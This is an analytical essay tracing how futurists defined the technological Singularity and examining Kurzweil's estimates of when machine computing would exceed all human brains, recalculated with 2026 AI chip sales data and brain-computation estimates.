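# The Singularity as a jump in combined human and machine thinking capacity

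## What did futurists around 2000 mean by the Singularity?

Futurists in the 1990s and early 2000s used "the Singularity" to mean a coming break in human history, which many of them expected in the first half of the twenty-first century. Some meant the arrival of a mind more intelligent than any human, and others meant technological change too fast for people to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the word, tied it to total thinking capacity, the combined processing capacity of all human brains and computers at a given time. Human brains add a nearly constant amount to this total, while computers add a growing amount. Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the point when machines would have multiplied the total many times over.

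Futurists often combined these ideas. When the novelist Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil took questions from the public in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), their host told the audience that the term meant both the "geometric rate of the growth of technology" and the superhuman machine that growth would lead to. Vinge and Kurzweil, however, meant different things by the term.

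### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in print in 1958, in a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be carrying humanity towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not explain in that sentence what would cause the break.

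The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He argued that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

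Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might bind a person to a computer so closely that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

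Vinge expected a bigger break than an ordinary invention would cause, and he based this on a comparison of speeds. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can try out a course of action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be as far from present humans as humans are from the lower animals, and that our existing models of the future would be useless.

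Vinge distinguished this from von Neumann's remark, which he read as a comment on ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He described how there could be enormous computing power without a Singularity. If engineers never learn to automate design work, hardware stops improving, and people have very powerful computers on which superhuman intelligence never emerges. This would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

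### The debate of 1998

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify the idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged, Hanson complained that many participants expected some great and rapid upheaval, yet "few seem to agree on what that is or why they think that". One participant had nanotechnology or quantum computers in mind, another a few decisive advances in AI, and no single view was discussed long enough for anybody to criticise it properly. Hanson had therefore asked everyone to discuss Vinge's version and leave their own aside.

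Vinge claimed that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for some more years, and that once it existed, progress would take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left everything else open, including whether the takeoff would be sudden or gradual and whether the Singularity would happen at all. He rated no Singularity second in likelihood on his list, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

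Hanson then gave up. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and complained that Vinge treated his dramatic opinions about dates and speeds as separate from the concept and would not defend them. The complaint is fair, because the restated claim is modest enough for many sceptics to accept and gives no date, speed or amount. Its threshold is also vague. If companies are already superhuman intelligences, as another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued, then the Singularity had already happened. Sullivan observed that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and said that people have put companies together out of language, money, writing and law.

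The programmer Hal Finney came closest to the quantity that Kurzweil would use. He compared total brainpower with total computer power and assumed that computer power would grow as computers improved and a richer world bought more of them. Computers would then dominate the combined total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as those of humans, problem-solving ability might rise by a similar factor, thousands of times and later millions. Hanson thought this might be a plausible way to think about growth but was not sure that Vinge had it in mind, and Vinge's 1993 essay suggests that Hanson's doubt was justified.

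### Exponential growth and Moore's law

Finney's sum depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each period, whereas linear growth adds a constant amount. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates the difference with lily pads that double every few days. The owner of a lake sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, thinks it safe to take a holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered, because seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128.

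Kurzweil held that most forecasters project the present pace of change forward and miss the acceleration, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He also used the phrase "knee of the curve" for the stage at which growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive. The phrase is a little misleading, because a pure exponential grows by the same percentage in every period, and the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

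The best-known case is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling. It describes the industry's record, and no law of physics guarantees it. Estimates of the doubling time ranged from eighteen months to two years. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2001) argued that computing power doubles faster than the number of transistors. Every two years, chips hold twice as many transistors and also run twice as fast, so their power quadruples, which means it doubles every year.

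These futurists knew that chips could not shrink for ever. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to last about twelve more years, and Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, expected it to reach its limit around 2010. Both thought this mattered little, because they regarded the chip as the latest in a series of five technologies. Kurzweil listed them in order: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next. In this view, each technology slows as it nears its limits, but a successor takes over and the overall curve continues upwards.

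Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, called the Singularity "the Spike" because of how an exponential curve looks on a graph, but he was less sure that the curve could be trusted. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, pointed out that an exponential is simply the next curve to try when a straight line does not fit, and called extending it into the future guesswork and faith. He gave the supposed rise towards superhuman intellects 5 out of 10 on a scale of bogusness. He found Moore's law convincing, and cited the record for the largest known prime number as evidence: 79 digits in 1951, 378,632 in 1996 and more than two million by June 1999. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the latest records came from a project that pooled volunteers' computers, so some of the rise reflects the use of more machines rather than faster ones.

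### Competing meanings

Curves like these soon began to change what the word meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to the change. In March 2000 he wrote to a programmers' magazine whose columnist had equated the Singularity with the rapid pace of change, and he later reposted the letter in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

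The confusion comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite limit. In the function y = 1/x, for example, y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give infinities and so stop describing anything. A futurist can use it to mean either the infinite quantity or the failure of the models. Yudkowsky maintained that Vinge had meant the failure of the models and that others had slipped back to the infinite quantity. Some of them extrapolated world population along a hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity in 2029. Yudkowsky himself had half-seriously imagined AI researchers who doubled the speed of computers at ever shorter intervals. He insisted that the word really meant "the rise of greater-than-human intelligence" and the breakdown of prediction that would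 follow from it.

Yudkowsky's account of the term's history is shaky. He credited Vinge with first using "Singularity" in futurism, but Vinge had credited von Neumann. Von Neumann's remark, as reported by Ulam, concerned accelerating progress in general, which is close to the sense Yudkowsky was rejecting. Kurzweil later quoted Ulam's sentence in support of his own view.

The Singularity Institute used the narrow meaning. The website Explaining the Future gives the institute's definition as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". *What is the Singularity?* (2010) uses the same words and lists technologies that might create such intelligence: AI, direct links between brains and computers, biological enhancement, genetic engineering, and brain scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate the brain. Any one of them would be enough if it reached the necessary level.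 Yudkowsky also thought people could steer the event, and in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) he complained that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting it.

Smart defined the Singularity as the point, some 20 to 140 years ahead, when technological change in our part of the universe would seem effectively instantaneous to present biological humans. He saw behind this a very long trend in which information processing passes from molecules to genes, nervous systems, culture and finally machines, needing less space, energy and time at each step. He rejected the view that the period afterwards must be incomprehensible, though he thought people would need to become something more than human to understand it.

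Broderick put the edge of the Spike where "the future starts to go completely opaque", soon after a human-level machine takes charge of its own development. He also reported Dan Clemmensen's forecast that a self-improving intelligence would emerge from the internet before May 2006, a date he found preposterous. The forecast proved wrong. Clemmensen himself had seen a problem with all such dates. If change accelerates steeply enough, most of what the Singularity requires will happen in the final year, so nobody can reasonably claim to see it coming a decade earlier. Broderick found this argument persuasive.

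Kurzweil's Edge essay first describes the Singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence, with microscopic machines in the bloodstream that connect neurons to computers. Later it describes the Singularity as a time when technology advances so quickly that there appears to be a "rupture in the fabric of human history". His 2005 book begins by defining the Singularity in terms of rapid pace and irreversible change, and soon afterwards calls it the culmination of the merger between people and their technology.

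In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), the philosopher Max More tried to sort out these meanings with Kurzweil, and they discussed three. The first is a wall, or horizon, beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. In the second, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, superintelligent AI arrives immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind. The third is a surge, a historically brief transition from the human condition to a posthuman one that different people might make at different times and in stages. More expected the surge, probably around the middle of the century. He distrusted talk of change "in the blink of an eye" because it encouraged believers to sit back and wait for a technological rapture.

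Kurzweil replied that his own theory implied at least a surge. A wall would require infinite change, and exponential growth never gets there. He supported this with a small model. Let V be the power of computers for a given cost and W the knowledge of how to build them. Assume that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then V grows at a rate proportional to itself,

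dV/dt = kV, so that V(t) = V(0) × e^(kt),

where k is a constant. That is plain exponential growth, and V is finite at every date. Kurzweil's data suggested something steeper, since the doubling time had fallen from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2002, but he still expected no infinity. At any moment, he thought, somebody would be able to understand the changes under way, though that somebody might be a superintelligence.

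| Author | What changes | What causes it | What counts as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Progress passes beyond human understanding | Any technology that produces a superhuman mind | The first superhuman intelligence |
| Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute | Humans cease to be the most intelligent minds | AI, brain enhancement or brain emulation | The first smarter-than-human intelligence |
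| Smart | The local rate of technological change | Ever more efficient information processing | Change that looks instantaneous to biological humans |
| Broderick | Human life as a whole | Runaway technology, above all self-improving machines | An opaque future, with no measurable threshold |
| More, in More and Kurzweil | The human condition becomes posthuman | Accelerating progress in several fields, including superintelligence | A brief transition in stages, with no single moment |
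| Kurzweil | Human life, as people merge with their machines | Exponential growth of information technology | An apparent rupture in history, dated by a vast growth in combined intelligence |

### Total thinking capacity as the marker

Under Vinge's definition and the institute's, one superhuman mind is enough for a Singularity, even if it adds almost nothing to the world's total thinking capacity, and no amount of lesser computing can substitute for it. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Smart and Broderick took the growth of information processing seriously as a cause, but they recognised the Singularity itself by the speed of change or the failure of foresight. For More, no single quantity could mark the event, because he thought it fairly likely that very long lives would come before superintelligence.

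Kurzweil is the exception. He treated the thinking capacity of biological humanity as fixed and expected machine computation to equal it around 2030. Yet he expected the Singularity only shortly before mid-century, so he evidently did not think equality was enough. The archived Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* quotes his reason: earlier advances in computing do "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". The word "our" reflects his view that machine thinking extends human thinking, which is why he could add the two together.

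Rapid change, merger and a larger total of thinking capacity go together only if people join their minds to the machines, the larger total speeds up technology, and the speed overwhelms anyone who stays as they are. Any of these conditions could fail without the others. Computers could come to do most of the world's thinking with no merger at all, or the total could multiply while daily life changed at its usual pace. Kurzweil wavered on how the Singularity would look to people who did not merge with machines. In 2005 he wrote that unenhanced humans would see a rupture in history, but in 2001 he had told the readers of Edge that people who chose to remain biological "really won't notice it", except that machines would seem to them to be transcendent servants.

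## How were human and machine thinking added up, and why did the sum point to 2045?

Kurzweil expressed the capacity of both brains and computers in calculations per second (cps) so that he could add them together. Engineers can measure a computer's speed, but a brain's capacity has to be estimated as the speed a computer would need to do the same work. Kurzweil multiplied one such estimate by the number of people and compared the result with the computing power that the world would produce in a year.

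### Moravec's comparison of brains and computers

Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, when he worked on computer vision. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) blamed much of the slow progress of AI on computers that were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow. He based this on the human visual system, which he estimated carries out 10,000 simple operations a second on images of a million points each, such as comparing every point with the average brightness around it. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so human vision was about 1.6 million times faster (10,000 × 160). He then cut this figure roughly tenfold, because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years.

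*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) makes a new estimate of the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

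Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison is weak support for the figure, because nobody had measured that share.

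In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly regular tissue, could represent the rest of the brain. He counted signals instead, assuming that the cortex contains about 10^8 small groups of neurons with 10^14 links between them, and that each link carries about 100 signals a second. If a computer needs one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that the retina might equally well have led him to overestimate the brain. He also thought that counting signals was a poor method, because how much useful computation they produce depends on how the neurons are connected.

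Moravec's own figure had risen a good deal by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he began in the 1970s with 10^12 operations per second, by counting switching events. He raised this to 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10^14 in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 by about 2030. The date hardly changed, even though the new target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, because the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

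### From one brain to ten billion

Moravec compared one machine with one brain. Kurzweil went on to multiply by the population, and in his 2001 count he used the kind of method that Moravec distrusted. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that the brain does most of its computing in the connections between neurons, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

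10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 cps per brain

2 × 10^16 cps × 10^10 people = 2 × 10^26 cps for the human race

Kurzweil called his estimates "conservatively high". The figure of ten billion people certainly was, since only about six billion were alive.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil changed to Moravec's method and asked how much computing would reproduce what each region of the brain does. He used three cases:

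- Moravec's retina gave about 10^14 cps for the whole brain.
- The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that locates sounds, and he estimated that matching human performance would take 10^11 cps. The brain regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of its neurons, which again gives about 10^14 cps.
- Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a piece of the cerebellum with 10^4 neurons, using 10^8 cps. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps.

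Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as evidence that the range was right, but that evidence is weaker than it looks because all three estimates share an assumption. Each starts from a region that deals with the senses or movement and assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size. If the regions used for reasoning and language need more or less, all three estimates will be wrong.

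To be cautious, Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 cps per brain, which makes 10^26 cps for ten billion people. He thought copying a particular person's mind might require a more detailed simulation, with about a thousand calculations for each signal between neurons. That would take 10^19 cps per brain, which he treated as an upper bound. His estimates for the human race therefore run from 10^24 to 10^29 cps, a factor of 100,000.

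Kurzweil was not worried by so wide a range, because under exponential growth a large error in the target changes the date only modestly. He calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he had assumed, the Singularity would come about eight years later. A millionfold error would delay it by about fifteen years, and a billionfold error by about twenty-one. These delays are short because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. If computing doubled every year, they would be ten, twenty and thirty years, and if it doubled every two years, they would be twenty, forty and sixty. Kurzweil was therefore right that his date did not depend much on neuroscience, but the same exponential growth made it depend heavily on the growth rate.

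### The crossover

The crossover is the date when total machine computation equals the estimated total of all human brains. Kurzweil dated it by assuming that the human total is fixed at about 10^26 calculations per second, and that the machine total is about a million times smaller but growing exponentially.

The first premise is fairly safe over a few decades. In his 2001 talk for Edge, Kurzweil said that the biological figure would stay at the same order of magnitude fifty years later. Even if the population doubled, machine capacity would need only one more doubling to match it. Better schooling or nutrition might help people think more productively, but it would not change a count based on neurons and connections.

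He drew different dates from the second premise in different talks. The gap of a million comes from his 2001 talk, in which he expected the crossover around 2030. A year later, in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he said "millions of times less" and placed the crossover in the 2020s, "at least from a hardware perspective".

Machines that started a million times behind would need twenty doublings to catch up, since 2^20 is about 1.05 million. At the yearly doubling that Kurzweil claimed for computing power, the crossover would have come in 2021, or sooner if the world also spent more on computers each year. A crossover in 2030 implies a doubling only about every 17 months. The later forecast fits his stated growth rate better. If machines were five million times behind, for example, they would need about 22 doublings, and yearly doubling from 2002 would close the gap in 2024.

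The figure of a million is itself doubtful. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a personal computer provided more than 10^9 cps and that the world spent more than $10^11 a year on computation. At $1,000 each, $10^11 would have bought 10^8 such computers, with a combined 10^17 cps, a billionth of the human total. Machines bought in earlier years would have added little because they were much slower.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* offers a possible explanation. In it, Kurzweil assumed that future computers would mostly perform the simple calculations used in neural networks, and that these cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones. The 2005 gap was a factor of a billion in ordinary calculations, but shrinks to about ten million if we count the simpler ones. Closing the billionfold gap takes thirty doublings, so yearly doubling would put the crossover around 2035, or a few years earlier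 if spending rose as Kurzweil expected.

### From the crossover to 2045

Kurzweil derived the year 2045 in a short passage of *The Singularity Is Near*, in the chapter that contains his brain estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The argument starts from the amount of computing that $1,000 will buy. Kurzweil expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each. Multiplying the computing that $1,000 buys by a billion gives the computing capacity that the world produces in a year.

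| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that $1,000 buys | 10^17 cps | 10^26 cps |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Capacity produced in a year | 10^26 cps | 10^35 cps |
| Multiple of all human brains (10^26 cps) | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The multiplication is correct, but the two columns are hard to reconcile. If the early 2030s means 2032, computing per dollar has to rise by a factor of a billion in thirteen years, which takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gave a more optimistic figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 cps per $1,000. From there, computing per dollar would have to double only about every eight months, which is close to the pace he expected by that time. But the world would then be producing a thousand times the capacity of all human brains each year in the early 2030s. The cautious figure therefore puts machines level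 with humans in the early 2030s, but reaching 10^26 cps per $1,000 by 2045 at close to his expected pace requires the optimistic one.

Kurzweil reached the optimistic figure of 10^20 cps by assuming that people would use chips designed for one repetitive task and borrow idle computers over the internet. Borrowing can greatly increase one buyer's computing power but not the world's total, because a count of all the computers produced already includes the idle ones. To the extent that the figure depends on borrowing, multiplying it by a billion purchases also counts the same machines more than once.

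Kurzweil's other dates for the same milestone are later. Elsewhere in the chapter he wrote that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains by 2050. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers and extended it, reaching 10^26 cps per $1,000 around 2049. On that curve, $1,000 would buy only about 2.4 × 10^24 cps in 2045. If the world spent $10^12 that year, it would produce about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, well short of a billion. The appendix also states that the resources available for computation were "already about one trillion dollars per year", ten times the figure in the chapter. Neither discrepancy would move the date by more than a few years at the growth rates Kurzweil expected, but they show that 2045 is less exact than it looks.

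### Why a billion?

By the crossover, machines would have roughly doubled the world's total thinking capacity, which was too small an increase for Kurzweil's Singularity. Yet he believed that machines with the same capacity as human brains would be more powerful. They would combine human skill at recognizing patterns with accurate memories, and they could share what they learned with one another. They would also run at full capacity all the time, whereas people use their 10^26 cps poorly. These advantages are reasons to expect a large effect soon after the crossover, which makes it harder to see why the Singularity would not come until the mid-2040s.

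Kurzweil (2005) gave another reason for the delay in *A singularity q + a*. He called the arrival of machines with the range and subtlety of human intelligence "just the precursor". Such machines would redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, and the Singularity would come when technology advanced too fast for unenhanced people to follow. This reasonably separates the two events, but it concerns the speed of progress. Kurzweil did not show that progress would become too fast to follow when yearly production reached a billion times the human total, rather than a thousand or a trillion times.

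AI Impacts objected to this gap. It argued that if the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when the hardware produced in a year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, or why the developments of the early 2030s would not already transform society. AI Impacts allowed that the billionfold figure might make some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened.

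The multiple of a billion seems to be a by-product of how Kurzweil set up the calculation. Since at least 2001, he had been interested in the date when $1,000 would buy as much computing as the whole human race has. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the world's yearly production on that date is a billion times the human total, whatever that total is. If Kurzweil had asked when $1 million would buy the same amount, the multiple would have been a million and the date would have been earlier. He used the size of a household purchase, which has no bearing on when society will be transformed.

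How much this matters depends on how fast computing grows. The table below holds spending at $10^12 a year and shows when yearly production of computing capacity would reach various multiples of the human total under two growth assumptions. The first follows Kurzweil's fitted curve. The second starts from his cautious figure for the early 2030s, dated here to 2032, and doubles it every year.

| Multiple of all human brains | Kurzweil's fitted curve | Doubling every year from 2032 |
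|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 | 2032 |
| 1,000 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 1,000,000 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2049 | 2062 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 2055 | 2072 |

If the curve is right, the choice of threshold matters little, because every multiple from one to a trillion falls within about thirty years. With yearly doubling the same multiples take forty years, and with slower growth they would take longer still. The objection is therefore serious for 2045 as the date of a particular event, but much weaker against the broader claim that machines will eventually account for almost the whole total, because that follows from continued growth at any of these rates.

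Kurzweil gave more than one multiple. In the chapter that gives the figure of a billion, he also described the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". The publisher's description of his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the year 2045 but describes people connecting their brains to AI and enhancing their intelligence "a millionfold". These figures are not all comparable, because the millionfold increase applies to people who merge with machines and the billion applies to a year's output of hardware. Still, the date has varied less than the multiple that is supposed to determine it.

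### Yearly production and existing brains

AI Impacts also pointed out that Kurzweil compared a stock, the capacity of all human brains that exist at one time, with a flow, the machine capacity that industry adds in a year. A proper comparison would use the capacity of all machines in use, including those built in earlier years.

This turns out to matter little, as AI Impacts itself noted. Suppose that production doubles every year. Last year's machines then add half as much capacity as this year's, those of the year before add a quarter, and so on:

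1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

However long the machines last, the stock is never more than twice the yearly flow, so using the stock instead brings the crossover forward by a year or two at most. Older machines count for more when growth is slower. If production doubles every two years and machines last five years, the stock is about 2.8 times the flow, and the crossover comes about three years earlier. This correction is negligible compared with a multiple of a billion. It also strengthens Kurzweil's argument, because the machine total is larger than the number he used.

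The difference between capacity and the computation actually done could be larger. Kurzweil estimated that at least 99 per cent of the capacity of computers on the internet was unused, and perhaps 99.9 per cent, yet he assumed that the machines of the 2030s would always work at their peak. If they were idle as much as those of 2005, they would do only a hundredth or a thousandth of the computing they could, and making up for that would take seven to ten more doublings. Kurzweil said that human brains are not fully used either, but he didn't estimate how much of their capacity is unused, so his estimates don't show when machines would do more thinking than people.

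## How does the count stand in 2026?

In late 2026 the world's AI chips can carry out roughly 8 × 10^22 operations a second. That may already equal the capacity of all human brains, or it may be ten thousand times smaller. Sales figures now give a fairly good estimate of the machine total, but estimates of the brain's capacity still differ by several orders of magnitude.

### The machine total

When Kurzweil made his forecasts, nobody had properly measured the world's computing capacity. Hilbert and López (2011) supplied a baseline in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* by adding up the computers in use. They found that general-purpose capacity grew by 58 per cent a year, doubling about every eighteen months. Kurzweil's own website, The Kurzweil Library (2011), reported their 2007 total as 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. In a passage quoted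 by Mother Jones (2011), they put this in the same "ballpark" as 10^17, the largest number of nerve impulses that one human brain could produce in a second. The computers' total was 64 times that single-brain figure.

Assuming growth of 58 per cent a year, the machine total in 2001 would have been about 4 × 10^17 instructions per second. Kurzweil's human total was about 240 million times larger, though he said that year that it was a million times larger. At the same growth rate, machines would have caught up around 2043 rather than 2030.

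Since then, AI chips have changed the count. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures their capacity against Nvidia's H100 chip. In *AI Chip Sales*, it divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for most AI work. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) rate a Huawei chip at about 1.55 × 10^15 such operations a second and count 600,000 of these chips as 460,000 H100s. One H100 therefore performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second.

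Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

The newest growth figure concerns the flow of new chips. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier fit by Epoch AI, which began in 2022 and so included the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, gave 3.3-fold a year and a doubling time of seven months. When a flow grows steadily for long enough, the stock comes to grow at the same rate. One doubling from the end of 2025 gives about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026:

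4 × 10^7 chips × 2 × 10^15 operations per second = 8 × 10^22 operations per second

This projection is fairly safe. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately reports that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the rate assumed here. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would move the crossover by only five months. Counting only running chips would delay it by three to six months.

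The total leaves out phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. If general-purpose computing capacity kept growing at 58 per cent a year after 2007, it would have reached about 4 × 10^22 instructions per second by 2026. Even if each instruction counted as four 8-bit operations, including these devices would bring the crossover forward by little more than a year.

### How many operations is a brain worth?

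The most thorough attempt to answer this is a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He compared several methods, and the most direct resembles the one Kurzweil used in 2001. It multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by the number of signals each one carries per second and by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of a signal:

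10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 operation = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 operations = 10^17 FLOP/s

Each factor is uncertain by ten or a hundred times, and the uncertainties multiply. The third factor is the hardest to estimate. One operation may be enough if a synapse simply passes on a signal of a certain strength, but a simulation needs many more if the synapse's response depends on the timing of earlier signals or if the branches of the receiving neuron also compute. Neuroscientists can observe these processes but often can't tell which of them matter for thinking and which only keep the cell alive.

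Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can imitate, as Moravec had done with the retina, and looked at the limits set by energy. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. If each operation erases at least about one bit, the brain can't do much more than about 10^21 operations a second.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21. The lower figure is a reasonable central estimate, and in powers of ten it lies in the middle of the range from 10^13 to 10^17. It isn't quite a best guess at what the brain does, because he was judging how much would be enough.

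### The crossover recalculated

With eight billion people and the central estimate, the calculation runs as follows:

8 × 10^9 brains × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s

8 × 10^24 ÷ 8 × 10^22 = 100

log2(100) × 0.75 years = 6.64 × 0.75 years = 5.0 years

Machine capacity is a hundredth of human capacity, so it must double 6.64 times to catch up. At nine months per doubling, that takes five years from the end of September 2026, which puts the crossover in autumn 2031. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's capacity and for slower growth.

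| FLOP/s per brain | Human total ÷ machine total | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 1 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^14 | 10 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 10^15 (central) | 100 | 2031 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil in 2005) | 1,000 | 2034 | 2036 | 2051 |
| 10^17 (high) | 10,000 | 2036 | 2040 | 2059 |
| 10^21 (near the energy limit) | 100,000,000 | 2046 | 2053 | 2093 |

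At the present growth rate, each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the crossover by two and a half years, so the crossover dates for estimates of 10^13 and 10^17 are only ten years apart. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of 10^16 now gives a crossover in 2034, a few years after the date he named in 2001.

The present growth rate will be hard to maintain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32 per cent growth a year. For capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending therefore has to grow about 1.9-fold a year. In its study of the frontier labs, Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Five more years of 1.9-fold growth would raise it to about $24 trillion a year, roughly a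 fifth of current world output. The high brain estimate requires ten years of such growth, which would raise investment to nearly $600 trillion a year, several times current world output.

Epoch AI therefore does not guarantee that investment will keep growing rapidly after 2026, and thinks that sustaining this growth would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. This makes the dates in the nine-month column look optimistic, increasingly so towards the bottom. The last column assumes that spending stops growing and only the chips improve. Its dates are three or four years too late for most rows, because buyers now add so much capacity each year that even flat spending would enlarge the stock quickly at first. On the central estimate, a crossover in the 2030s still seems more likely than not, since it needs much less growth in spending than a crossover in 2031.

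On the low estimate, machines have already caught up. If so, nobody noticed the crossover, which is some evidence against treating it as important. The lack of notice may also mean that the low estimate is wrong.

Hardware that matches the brain's operations does not necessarily match its thinking. Carlsmith estimated how much hardware would be enough to match a brain if it ran the right software, and most AI chips run something else. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other work, including recommending posts and choosing advertisements on social media, which counts toward the total as much as proving theorems does.

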